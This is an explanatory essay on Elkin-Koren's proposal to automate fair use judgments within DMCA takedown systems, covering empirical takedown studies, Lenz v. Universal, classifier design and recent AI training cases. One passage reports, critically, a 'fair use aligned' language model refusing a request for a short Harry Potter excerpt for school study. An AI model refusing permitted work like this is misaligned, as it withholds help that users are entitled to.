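# Niva Elkin-Koren's "Fair Use by Design" (2017) and the automation of legal standards

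## Why did automated copyright enforcement seem to threaten fair use?

*Fair Use by Design* (2017) is the published text of a copyright lecture that Niva Elkin-Koren gave at UCLA's law school. It is about what happens to fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without a licence, once software instead of judges settles most disputes about copying online. Elkin-Koren thought that fair use was withering and that the remedy was to build it into the software.

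Elkin-Koren is an Israeli law professor. According to her curriculum vitae, she taught at the University of Haifa from 1995, founded its Center for Law and Technology in 2003 and moved to Tel Aviv University in 2020. Her doctoral dissertation, finished at Stanford in 1995, was about copyright reform in a digital era. In *The New Frontiers of User Rights* (2016), she argued that fair use is a right belonging to users and more than a defence for people being sued. "Fair Use by Design" was part of a lecture series commemorating Melville Nimmer, who was among the first to point out that copyright can conflict with free speech. Fair use is one of the parts of US law meant to keep the two compatible.

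### The doctrine

Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 names some typical fair purposes, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then tells courts to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or educational
- the nature of the copied work
- the amount taken, in relation to the whole work
- the effect of the use on the work's market or value

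The section does not weight these or set thresholds, so no number of seconds or lines is safe to copy in every case. The outcome often depends largely on whether a use is transformative, meaning that it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. In a case about HathiTrust, a digital library shared by universities, a federal appeals court found that digitising copyrighted books for a search tool was fair use. The tool showed readers only which books and pages contained their search terms, so it served a different purpose from the books themselves.

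Fair use is what lawyers call a standard, which means a court works out what it required afterwards, from the facts. "Drive reasonably" is also a standard, whereas a speed limit is a rule because the legislature fixes its content in advance. A roadside camera can enforce a speed limit, but judging whether someone drove reasonably requires knowing about the rain, the traffic and perhaps a passenger in labour. Elkin-Koren valued fair use for being a standard because courts can adapt it to technologies that Congress never imagined, though only if disputes reach them.

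### From complaint to removal

Most disputes do not reach a court, because of a procedure that Congress created in 1998 in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 of US copyright law, which the DMCA added, protects online hosts from liability for what their users post if the hosts meet certain conditions. The main condition is notice and takedown, which works as follows on a site such as YouTube.

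1. A right holder, or an agent acting for one, sends the host a notice. It identifies the work and the offending material, and it states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use.
2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the user.
3. The user may reply with a counter notice. This carries a signature and contact details, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
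4. The host passes the counter notice on to the right holder and puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the right holder reports having sued.

A judge becomes involved only if the right holder sues at the last step. Hosts also have an incentive to remove doubtful items, because keeping one up risks their immunity, while taking down a lawful one in good faith carries very little risk. The main deterrent against false complaints is section 512(f), which imposes liability for damages on anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing. It also covers users who send false counter notices.

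Congress designed the notice-and-takedown procedure for complaints written by people. By the middle of the 2010s, large right holders were hiring specialist agencies whose software searched the web and sent complaints automatically. Carpou (2016), in *Robots, Pirates, and the Rise of the Automated Takedown Regime*, defined these "robo notices" as requests sent without a human looking at the material first. Elkin-Koren cited Google's own count of the requests it received in 2015, which asked it to remove 558 million web addresses from its search results. Companies that received requests on this scale automated their processing too, so software often handled both the소complaint and the response.

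Some platforms went further than the DMCA requires. YouTube's Content ID uses reference files, which are copies of songs or films supplied by right holders. The system derives an identifying code from each file and compares every new upload with the collection. When it finds a match, the right holder can have the video blocked, leave it up and collect data about its viewers, or leave it up and take the advertising money. A match shows that two recordings share material but not why the uploader used it, and the purpose of the use is part of the first factor in section 107. Because Content ID is a voluntary arrangement outside the statutory procedure, a video can be blocked without anyone first sending a DMCA notice, which must include a statement of good faith.

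### What the counts can and cannot show

Elkin-Koren cited anecdotes of material being taken down even though it appeared lawful. A claim by Sony Music took down a 24-minute lecture on copyright by the Harvard professor William Fisher, who had played about a minute of a song and a cover version of it to make a teaching point. Samsung filed notices against video game parodies that used its Galaxy Note 7 phone as a bomb. Her systematic evidence came mainly from two studies of takedown requests sent to Google, which support her to different degrees.

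Elkin-Koren conducted the first study with Sharon Bar-Ziv. They drew a random sample of about 10,000 takedown requests aimed at Israeli web addresses over six months (9,890 in the version published in 2018) and coded each by hand. Only 34 percent alleged copyright infringement. The rest complained that pages were inaccurate, defamatory or misleading, for which the DMCA offers no remedy. One sender made about 65 percent of all the requests.

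These last two figures overlap heavily. In a review of research on wrongful removals, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) noted that a single abusive requester had sent most of the non-copyright complaints. Without that sender, copyright claims would probably make up most of the sample. At least 88 percent of the copyright claims pointed to clear infringement, and 5 percent to uses that were probably lawful. Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of empirical studies, reports that 87 percent of the copyright claims concerned software, where parody and commentary seldom arise. The Israeli sample is therefore good evidence that one determined person can submit thousands of improper complaints, but it provides rather little evidence about fair use.

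The second study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), bears directly on fair use. It drew on more than 108 million takedown requests that Google and a few other companies had received and sent to Lumen, a public archive. The requests dated from May to October 2013, and nearly all concerned Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826, all apparently automated. In 4.2 percent, the material plainly was not the work named in the complaint. For example, one request from BPI, the British record labels' trade association, named works by the singer Usher but targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. In 7.3 percent, the researchers saw features that weigh towards fair use. Most of these involved remixes, mashups and cover versions, along with a group of ringtones.

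Urban and colleagues flagged these requests but did not conclude that the uses were fair, because they lacked the information for a full four-factor analysis and expected the merits to vary. Across the whole archive, 7.3 percent would be around 8 million requests in six months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.4 million from sampling error. The true share of doubtful requests could well be higher, because the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the page had vanished, as it had in about a quarter of cases. Still, nobody knows how many of the flagged uses a court would have found fair.

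Elkin-Koren also cited the same team's separate sample of complaints to Google's image search, in which one sender accounted for 53 percent of them. She took this, with her Israeli result, as a sign that the "algorithmic" regime is extremely vulnerable to misuse. But Urban and colleagues describe that sender as a private individual in a quarrel over modelling photographs, and say that the image search requests did not come from automated detection systems. The system was open to misuse, but in this case a person misused it without automated detection.

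The archive has a larger gap, because Google did not send it complaints about YouTube, where Content ID operates. More fundamentally, a filter that stops an upload produces no complaint to archive, and some people who expect a block will not try to upload. Elkin-Koren conceded that works "completely absent" from the web are impossible to measure. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, also found no easy way to compare the lawful speech lost through misuse of takedowns with the lawful speech that hosts can carry because the law protects them. The overall harm to fair use was therefore inferred from incentives and from samples of takedown complaints, which belong to a related but separate system.

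An experiment by Elkin-Koren and Maayan Perel offers somewhat more direct evidence. They uploaded test material to popular Israeli hosting sites and then filed copyright complaints about it. *The New Frontiers of User Rights* reports that a quarter of the video sites seemed to filter some uploads before any complaint. One test item was a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers regarded as clear fair use. A quarter of the sites that had accepted it took it down on request. A third of the image sites removed pictures that infringed nothing. But only half of the video sites removed the infringing clips after a complaint, so the errors included leaving infringing material up as well as removing lawful material.

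### The dancing baby

The choice of test video was probably deliberate, since the best-known dispute in this field also involved a small child and a pop song. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video on YouTube of her two children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, the music company that enforced Prince's publishing rights at the time, had it removed that June. Lenz's first counter notice failed because she had not properly made the statement under penalty of perjury. She found a lawyer who worked for free, sent another counter notice, and had the video back in mid-July, about six weeks after its removal. She then sued under section 512(f), claiming that Universal had misrepresented her video as infringing.

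An assistant in Universal's legal department, not software, chose this video. According to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music*, as amended in March 2016, he searched YouTube for Prince songs every day and watched what came up. Under his guidelines, he considered whether the song was recognisable and whether it was the focus of the video, but the guidelines did not mention fair use. He put Lenz's clip in a notice with more than 200 others. *Lenz* is thus a weak example of machine error, though it shows that fair use can go unconsidered even when a person watches the whole clip.

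The court held that a right holder must consider fair use before sending a notice. The notice has to state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the copying, and the judges concluded that the law does authorise fair use, because section 107 states that a fair use "is not an infringement". They rejected Universal's argument that fair use merely excuses an infringement after the fact and that a complainant therefore need not consider it.

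The court then made the duty hard to enforce. A majority held that good faith is subjective, so a sender is not liable if it actually believed the use was not fair, however unreasonable that belief was. A sender who only pretends to consider fair use can still be liable, and the majority left for trial the question of whether Universal had formed any belief at all. Judge Milan Smith dissented on this point. He thought Universal's actions could not amount to a good-faith belief about fair use and that Lenz should win without a trial.

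The trial never took place. The Supreme Court turned down petitions from both sides, and Donahue (2018), in *YouTube 'Dancing Baby' Copyright Case Ends In Settlement*, reported on court filings of 6 June 2018 announcing a settlement. Its terms are confidential, according to Courthouse News, which also quoted Lenz as saying that Universal's review process had become much better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose lawyers represented Lenz, celebrated the precedent the case had set, but the technology news site Techdirt complained that section 512(f) was still ineffective. Both have a point, because the duty to consider fair use survived, but no court ever decided whether Universal had breached it or whether the video was fair use.

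### Why users seldom answered back

The counter notice was supposed to correct mistakes like this one, and Elkin-Koren gave several reasons why it did not. Search engines don't have to tell anyone when they remove a link, so the page's owner may never find out. Most of those who do find out are not equipped to fill in the legal form, as Lenz's first attempt illustrates. YouTube warns users that it will forward their personal details to the right holder, and some right holders have published these. Users also have to accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and they risk having to pay damages if they misrepresent the facts.

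The online services that Urban and colleagues interviewed likewise described the procedure as impractical and little used. Elkin-Koren and Bar-Ziv found no counter notices in their Israeli data, but this is to be expected in a sample of search removal requests, where no one has to notify the owner. The Stanford review cites a 2019 survey by Jon Penney in which only 34 percent of 1,296 respondents said they would contest a removal they believed to be wrong. But in a 2020 French government survey, also described in the review, 58 percent of users whose uploads had been blocked had challenged the latest decision, and more than half of those challenges succeeded. People may be more willing to object than the DMCA record suggests, at least when they know about the block.

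Elkin-Koren's broadest conclusion was that automation had reversed the default of copyright law. Copyrighted material had once been available unless someone proved that it infringed, but she wrote that whatever the algorithms detected now disappeared unless the right holder had explicitly authorised it. This overstates what was happening across the whole internet in 2017. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues studied still received few notices and had people review them, and a Content ID match often leads to advertising instead of a block. Her claim better describes the largest platforms, where a right holder who objects to a use gets it removed before any argument about fairness, which happens only if the user starts it.

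The duty announced in *Lenz*, to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, might have restored the protection fair use had before enforcement was automated, but Elkin-Koren doubted that anyone could carry it out manually. Having thousands of low-paid "click workers" weigh four factors for each of several hundred million requests would make notice and takedown unworkable, and right holders do need some way to deal with mass piracy. She concluded that fair use could counter automated removal only if it was automated too.

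## How would a machine judge fair use, and can it be done?

The phrase "fair use by design" draws on the older idea that a system's design can regulate behaviour much as a statute does. In the 1990s the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg wrote of a "Lex Informatica", meaning technical standards that carry out information policy, and Lawrence Lessig coined the slogan "code is law". Helen Nissenbaum and Batya Friedman studied the values that computer systems embody and urged designers to build values in from the start. The best-known result is privacy by design, which Ontario's privacy commissioner adopted and the European Union wrote into the data protection law that took effect in 2018. Elkin-Koren asked whether engineers could do something similar for fair use. The comparison is fairly loose, because a company can protect privacy by collecting less data about everyone, whereas fair use needs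 a judgment about each use.

### The early doubts

Lawyers and computer scientists argued about whether software could judge fair use in the early 2000s, when media companies were developing digital rights management, software that controls what buyers can do with a film or song. Burk and Cohen (2001), in *Fair Use Infrastructure for Rights Management Systems*, doubted that programmers could write fair use into such software. Doing so would take "a bewildering degree of complexity and an impossible level of prescience", since programmers would have to foresee both how people would use works and how courts would rule. They proposed requiring some built-in flexibility, together with "key escrow", in which an outside body holds keys that can unlock protected works.

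In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that a system that got every fair use judgment right would be a "judge on a chip", which was infeasible at the time. Yu (2020), in *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*, cites two of his reasons. Software lacks information about the circumstances of a use, and the fourth factor requires economic reasoning that even trained people find hard. The law professor Mark Lemley went further in 2007, predicting that software might someday recognise a copied picture but would never determine whether the copy was fair.

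Elkin-Koren replied that doctors, banks and courts already used AI for decisions she considered far more complex than fair use. This argument is weak because the use of these systems doesn't show that they are accurate. Her source on criminal sentencing was ProPublica's investigation "Machine Bias", which, as Yu notes, found that the software was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as high-risk.

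She had a better argument in the robo notices. The software that sends them already applies a flexible legal standard, "substantial similarity", and often gets it wrong, so a rough test for fair use only has to improve on that. Barbara Fox and Brian LaMacchia, software architects at Microsoft, had made the related argument in 2003 that engineers could model a useful subset of fair uses even if nobody could model the whole doctrine. Felten's point about missing circumstances is harder to answer, since even a better program cannot use facts it does not have.

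### From hand-written proxies to learned patterns

Elkin-Koren's answer was that software could look for those facts outside the copied file. She first described a program whose authors would choose signs to stand in for the factors:

- For the purpose of the use, the program could check for a .edu or .gov address, look the user up in an external database, or read a tag in which the uploader called the use educational, commercial or personal. Advertisements would suggest a commercial use.
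- For the amount taken, it could give a higher fair use score when the similarity was less than 10 percent.
- For the effect on the market, it could use the commercial nature of the use as a proxy.

Elkin-Koren offered no proxy for the nature of the copied work. To identify transformative use, she suggested looking for differences in purpose between the two works, but conceded that this might miss nuances.

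Real disputes show how such proxies can fail. The Harvard copyright lecture that Sony Music had taken down included about 45 seconds of one song, which is over 10 percent of any song shorter than seven and a half minutes. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), as Burk and Cohen recount, the Supreme Court held that a rap parody might be fair use even though 2 Live Crew sold it for profit after failing to get a licence. A program using these proxies would count the sale against the parody under both purpose and market effect. It could also wrongly favour a use because the amount taken was small. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Court held that even a short excerpt weighed against fair use because it was the "heart" of the book.

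Yu thought data could help locate the heart of a work. Amazon knows which passages Kindle readers highlight, and Netflix knows which scenes viewers replay. He admitted that these are imperfect proxies, and a right holder or video platform may not have the data.

Elkin-Koren preferred machine learning because fair use is difficult to program explicitly. In supervised training, the system would learn from decided cases using the parameters and clusters that legal scholars had found important. In unsupervised training, it would look for its own clusters in the litigated cases. Someone would still have to attach outcomes to those clusters, since grouping similar cases does not show which side tends to win. Either way, she expected new rulings to keep the system up to date.

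### Scores, reviewers and courts

The system would produce a fair use score, an estimated probability that a use is fair, but would not decide the question itself. People would review cases that the software had flagged but could not settle. Elkin-Koren thought a right holder should not send a notice if the score is near 100 percent, and may send one if it is zero. She left it to the courts to decide which scores in between, such as 34 or 69 percent, are compatible with a good-faith belief that the use is not fair.

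Judges would examine the system instead of the individual video. A learned model may contain nothing that a judge would recognise as the four factors, so Elkin-Koren suggested testing its results against courts' fair use rulings. Courts could set acceptable error rates and say when a person must review the material. They might also develop procedures for ruling on a system in advance. A right holder who used a reasonable system could then show good faith even if a court later found the particular use fair.

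This would be a stricter requirement than the one in *Lenz*, under which an honest belief is enough even if it is unreasonable. Running a good classifier would help a right holder prove that it had considered fair use, but so might a quick look by an employee. Unless courts or Congress made reasonableness the test, right holders would have little legal reason to pay for the classifier.

The Ninth Circuit briefly seemed receptive to automation. In its original *Lenz* opinion of 2015, it noted "without passing judgment" that algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for processing large amounts of content while still considering fair use. Drawing on a brief supporting Lenz, it suggested that a program might be enough if it identified uploads whose video and audio both matched the same copyrighted work and which consisted almost entirely of that work. People could review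 the rest. The court dropped this passage from the amended opinion of March 2016. Burk, in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, found the removal unsurprising, noting that Universal had searched by hand and that it was unclear whether software could consider fair use at all.

The withdrawn example was also much less ambitious than a fair use score. It would have identified nearly complete copies, for which a fair use defence is usually weak, and would not have weighed the four factors. Lenz's clip would have gone to a human reviewer, because she had filmed the video herself and only the music could match.

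Yu proposed using the score on a platform such as YouTube. The platform would release an upload if the probability of fair use was above 75 percent and block it if it was below 50 percent. For probabilities in between, it would hold the revenue in escrow for perhaps six months or a year. These decisions would be provisional, and a court that later found infringement could order the platform to pay the money to the right holder. A neutral body would supervise the development of the algorithms, and auditors would check the training data and the results as well as the code.

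Yu stressed that legislators could choose other thresholds. The choice matters because, if the scores are accurate, 49 of every 100 uses that score 49 percent are fair, and the thresholds in his example would block all of them. Escrow also helps neither side much when the upload is a home video that earns nothing.

### How much would people still have to review?

Suppose right holders' software prepares 1,000,000 takedown notices, of which 73,000 concern possibly fair uses. In a two-stage system, a classifier checks the notices and people review every one it flags. Suppose also that the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, both for possibly fair uses and for the rest. The 7.3 percent rate is the share of takedown requests in which Urban and colleagues saw possible fair use, and the other inputs are invented.

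| | Flagged for review | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possibly fair uses | 65,700 | 7,300 | 73,000 |
| Other notices | 92,700 | 834,300 | 927,000 |
| Total | 158,400 | 841,600 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier cuts the reviewers' work by 84 percent, but more than half of the notices they read are false alarms, because notices that should not be flagged far outnumber those that should. Google received requests to remove 558 million web addresses in 2015. At the same proportions, people would have to check about 88 million of them.

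Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of such a system. A program that never flagged fair use would classify 92.7 percent of these notices correctly, compared with the classifier's 90 percent, but would protect no fair uses. Courts would need to set a separate limit on the share of fair uses that a system misses.

Burk objected that human oversight could not correct both kinds of error at a reasonable cost. Software can wrongly excuse infringement, which worries right holders, or fail to recognise fair use, which hurts the public more. People would have to review every decision to catch both, and that would remove the savings from automation. In the example, the 7,300 missed fair uses are scattered among 841,600 unflagged notices, and reviewers would have to read all of those notices to find every missed use.

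Elkin-Koren wanted an acceptable error rate, not perfection. Auditors could estimate how many wrongful takedowns the system missed by checking a random sample of unflagged notices, since 10,000 of these would contain about 87 misses. The estimate would show whether the system was accurate enough, but it would not help most of the users whose material had been wrongly removed. They would still need to send counter notices, which people seldom do.

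Burk's point about incentives is harder to answer. He expected right holders or platforms to build these systems, with little or no input from users. The companies paying for human review would have more reason to look for infringements the software had labeled fair than for fair uses it had labeled infringing.

### What the tests have measured

Whether any system could reach 90 percent is an empirical question. Elkin-Koren was optimistic because studies had found patterns in fair use decisions. As Elkin-Koren summarises it, Barton Beebe's study of more than 300 cases from 1978 to 2005 found that the first and fourth factors mattered most. Judges' findings on the fourth factor correlated almost perfectly with the outcome. That correlation is of limited help to a machine, because the finding is part of the judge's decision, and no judge has made one about a new upload.

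Matthew Sag's 2012 study, *Predicting Fair Use*, is closer to what a classifier would need. He coded the facts of more than 280 federal district court cases and measured which facts were associated with a finding of fair use. Defendants did better when the plaintiff was an individual rather than a corporation. A system trained on these cases might therefore learn to predict fair use more often when the plaintiff is an individual, although section 107 draws no such distinction.

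More recent projects use large language models, which can at least write out an analysis of the four factors. Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a prototype to help people whose material has been taken down. Fisher is the professor whose lecture Sony had removed. The prototype searches a database of 209 cases and 283 opinions for relevant precedents, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model then uses to analyse the dispute.

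The search works on separate passages about the facts, each factor and the conclusion. It ranks precedents by this formula, in which the three weights add up to 1:

score = (weight₁ × text similarity) + (weight₂ × citation authority) + (weight₃ × court rank)

Citation authority comes from PageRank, which scores a case higher when influential cases cite it. The researchers tried the search on 20 unresolved copyright complaints. Ranking by text alone produced an average authority score of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighting the three components equally raised this to 0.213 but lowered average text similarity from 0.753 to 0.521.

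The improvement in authority was almost guaranteed, because the second method selected cases partly for their authority. Ho and colleagues called the trade-off unsurprising and warned that it might make the fair use analysis worse. They did not test whether the prototype's conclusions were correct, and the complaints were unresolved, so there were no verdicts to compare them with.

Their method also gives too little weight to *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, an important 2023 Supreme Court ruling on fair use, because later cases have had little time to cite it. Elkin-Koren had expected new rulings to keep a system current, but this one could be in the database and still rank too low to reach the model.

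Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, trained a "fair use aligned" model to control its own output rather than to judge other people's uploads. They trained it first on 252 court proceedings, then on 9,000 pairs of answers to risky requests, with lawyers marking the preferable answer in each pair. Ten copyright experts rated its answers about 8 out of 10 on average for being lawful and helpful.

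Those ratings do not show that the model can distinguish fair uses from unfair ones. In one example, a user asks for the first 100 words of a Harry Potter novel to study for school. The model's reply refuses the request on the ground that verbatim excerpts may not comply with fair use, and offers other help. The excerpt is short and the purpose is educational, so a filter that treated uploads this way would probably block too much.

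A fair use classifier could look accurate simply by learning that most takedown notices concern plain infringement. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found a similar problem in *Predicting the Court*, which asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of their success with individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. They also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions.

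### Why court cases may be poor training data

Even a model that predicted court decisions well might do badly on ordinary uploads. People rarely go to court over a home video, and Burk and Cohen observed that few litigated cases had involved private, noncommercial defendants. Lawsuits also tend to arise when both sides think they might win. Yu quotes the Australian Law Reform Commission as saying that if the outcome were predictable, the parties would probably have settled or never sued.

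Yu also expected a system trained on parodies of entertainment to give very different results from one trained on textbooks and other teaching materials. He quoted the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who found most kinds of fair use generally predictable, except in education and research, where judges have taken starkly different views. Elkin-Koren's proxies look simplest in education, because software can easily detect a .edu address, but knowing that the user is a university does not settle how a court would rule.

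Developers could instead ask lawyers to label a large sample of ordinary uploads. The training data would be more representative, but the score would estimate the lawyers' opinions, and courts would have ruled on few, if any, of the examples.

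## Does fair use remain a flexible standard once it is automated?

Automation could change fair use even if a system's scores closely matched past rulings. A court decides what the standard requires after hearing the facts of a case, but software needs a method before it evaluates an upload. If right holders and platforms used one method for millions of decisions a day, that method could determine in practice what counts as fair use for most people.

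### Rules, standards and machines

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in a 1992 article. Most of the work of making a rule comes in advance, when lawmakers decide what it should require. A standard takes less work to write, but people then have to guess how it applies to them, and courts have to work out its content in each dispute. A rule therefore tends to cost less overall when similar situations come up often, and a standard when they are rare or varied. Online copying is both frequent and varied, so neither form suits it well.

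Rules and standards also become more alike over time. Burk draws on a 1988 article by the property scholar Carol Rose, who observed that rules collect exceptions until they resemble standards, while courts applying standards adopt shortcuts that work like rules. The Supreme Court gave lower courts such a shortcut for fair use in 1984, when it described commercial uses as presumptively unfair. It rejected that shortcut ten years later in *Campbell*, the case about 2 Live Crew's parody, but it could do so only because a dispute had reached it.

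Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in 2017 that machines would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Software would issue "microdirectives", each an instruction for one person in one situation. A driver might see a speed limit set for that road in that day's rain. People would know what the law required before they acted, as under a rule, and the instruction would fit the facts, as under a standard. Burk thought they overstated what the technology could do and ignored the cost of building and running it. Elkin-Koren's proposal is more modest, since a fair use score gives the right holder a probability and does not tell the user what to do.

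Elkin-Koren did want fair use to become more rule-like, though. In *Rulifying Fair Use* (2017), she and Orit Fischman-Afori argued that the doctrine's open-endedness should not stop courts from developing its abstract principles into guiding rules. Their earlier paper, *Taking Users' Rights to the Next Level* (2014), had suggested drawing such rules from codes of best practice that grow out of particular fields, such as the one documentary filmmakers published in 2005. A court could ask whether a user had reasonably complied with the code, instead of deciding whether the use was fair, and limit the liability of a user who had complied.

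"Fair Use by Design" similarly lets reasonable reliance on a system take the place of a ruling on the use. But a code of best practice protects a user who follows it, whereas an approved system protects a right holder who has something taken down.

### Two claims about the courts

Elkin-Koren wrote that her solution "will not compromise the flexibility and the discretion" that courts have in fair use cases. She also expected courts to move from judging uses afterwards to examining systems in advance, a shift that "may transform legal analysis".

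Both claims can be true, because they concern different lawsuits. When a right holder sues a user for infringement, the judge can find the use fair however low the system scored it. When a user sues over a wrongful takedown, as Lenz did, the court would ask whether the right holder had relied on a reasonable system, and might never analyse whether the use was fair. This would be a small loss, since the courts in *Lenz* never ruled on whether the video was fair use.

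More seriously, the system needs new rulings to learn from. A more predictable legal regime, which Elkin-Koren counted as a benefit, also gives people less reason to litigate. If courts mostly approved systems, they might issue fewer of the rulings needed to keep those systems up to date. Elkin-Koren did not say whether a court's approval would lapse when the law changed.

Elkin-Koren warned that writing one interpretation of fair use into code could make the doctrine rigid, but she expected machine learning to help prevent this. Burk thought machine-learning systems would distort fair use too.

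### Patterns and the people who choose them

Burk borrows an example from the computer scientist Bill Smart, who pointed out that a "face detector" really detects sets of pixel values that often went with faces in its training pictures. Burk argues that a fair use system would likewise detect numbers that often went with findings of fair use, and a person would still have to decide which correlations mattered. For example, data miners once found that the S&P 500 share index moved closely with butter production in Bangladesh, and a person had to judge that the correlation was spurious.

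Yu asked whether society might accept automated decisions if they agreed closely enough with those of judges. Most people who rely on fair use already guess what a judge would decide. He found little research on whether precise rulings promote creativity better than highly probable ones. His argument is strongest for takedowns, where a court would probably never have ruled on the use. It is weaker if the software's decision is final, and Yu wanted courts to be able to overrule it.

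Burk was also concerned about who would make the choices that automating fair use requires. To estimate market harm, a developer needs a model of the market and data to put in it. Someone must also decide how much weight to give the percentage copied and how to sort works and uses into categories. Burk accepted that judges and legislators have biases too, and that judges do not fully reveal their reasoning. But they are publicly accountable, whereas the engineers making these choices would be largely invisible.

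In an experiment that Yu cites, researchers asked three teams to turn part of New York State's traffic law into software that would find violations in real driving data. The teams' versions varied, which suggests how much the choice of programmer can matter. Traffic law consists largely of rules, so programmers would probably differ even more over a standard like fair use.

Yu replied that people seldom admit their biases, whereas testers can measure a machine's errors and correct them. Burk doubted that auditors could do this reliably. Companies may claim that their code is a trade secret, judges may not understand it, and even experts may be unable to say what a machine-learning system has learned. When Google's image software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, its engineers could not find the cause, so they stopped the program from using that label. Yet the same example shows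 that people can spot a serious fault from the results alone. Elkin-Koren's plan to compare a system's results with court rulings does not require understanding how the system works, though the comparison would not show how to repair it.

### Keeping up with the law

A system also has to follow a doctrine that changes. The Supreme Court adopted transformative use in 1994, for example, although Section 107 does not mention it. Burk feared that software would keep applying fair use as it stood when the software was designed. He also argued that updating "almost assures" divergence, because each update interacts unpredictably with other software and data. This second point seems overstated. Updates can have side effects, but they can also bring a system closer to the law. Yu accepted that systems would always lag behind the law, but noted that people who send takedown notices do not always follow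 the latest decisions either.

*Warhol v. Goldsmith* shows what an update would involve. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one of them to a magazine publisher. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith. The photograph and the licensed portrait served substantially the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and new meaning was not enough by itself to make the use transformative.

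A developer could add *Warhol* to the training data within days, but retraining alone does not guarantee that a system is current. If the ruling counted as one more case alongside the 280 or so that Sag coded, it would make up less than 0.4 percent of the data, and older decisions that gave more weight to new meaning would remain. A lower-court judge has to follow the Supreme Court at once. To get the same effect, the developer would have to make two legal judgments: how much extra weight to give *Warhol* and which earlier cases it had undermined. A language model could adapt faster if its search tool found the opinion and supplied it before each analysis.

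Two rulings from June 2025 are a harder test, because the judges reached similar results for conflicting reasons. Both sat in the same federal district in California, and both had to decide whether AI companies could train language models on copyrighted books without permission. Troutman's *Judges Take Divergent Paths to Find AI Training “Fair Use”* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two, traces their disagreement over the fourth factor:

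- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. He held that any competing works that resulted were not the kind of competition that concerns copyright law.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this analogy "inapt", because one person could use a model to produce countless competing works. He thought that a flood of such works could harm the market for the originals, a theory known as market dilution.

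Both judges nevertheless found the training fair. Bruni writes in *Training on Trial* that Chhabria did not apply the dilution theory because the record lacked evidence for it, and that he suggested better-prepared plaintiffs might succeed. The judges also differed over pirated books. Alsup held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's pirated library, and the company then settled for $1.5 billion. Chhabria did not treat the source of the copies as decisive.

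Neither case concerned an upload to a video site, but every fair use case involves the fourth factor. A program that learned only from outcomes would record two findings that training was fair and miss Chhabria's suggestion that the next group of authors might win. If it learned from the reasoning instead, it would find that the two judges openly disagreed. Retraining could not settle which judge was right, so at best the program could give a less confident score.

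Appeals have not resolved the disagreement. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. This was the first appellate decision on AI training and fair use, but the court called the case an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it was not about generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

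Commentators disagree about the ruling's reach and its merits. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by a right holders' group, Madigan (2026) saw a warning for companies such as Meta. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance called the decision a disservice to fair use. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported that the authors suing Meta had asked Chhabria in June 2026 to let them appeal. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November, courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

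These cases also matter to anyone building a fair use classifier. Burk noted the irony that developers might need to rely on fair use to copy the material they use to train a system to recognize fair use. Court opinions are free to copy, but after the Ross ruling, training a competing product on a publisher's summaries of them could be risky.

### When people treat the output as the law

Burk's main fear was that users and courts would adapt to the software until its output became the law. His historical evidence is a set of guidelines on classroom photocopying, which educators, publishers and others negotiated during the 1976 revision of the Copyright Act. They defined a "brief" extract with numbers such as these:

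- a complete poem of less than 250 words, on no more than two pages
- a complete article, story or essay of less than 2,500 words
- a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10 percent of the work, whichever is less, but with a minimum of 500 words

Congress never enacted the guidelines, and a court might well find a longer extract fair. Burk and Cohen, quoted by Yu, called the guidelines "a floor rather than a ceiling". But employers and professional societies often advised people to stay within them. Copyright owners cited them in lawsuits as the boundary of fair use, and some courts accepted them as an indication of what was fair. Burk thought the numbers caught on because they were easier to understand and apply than the four factors.

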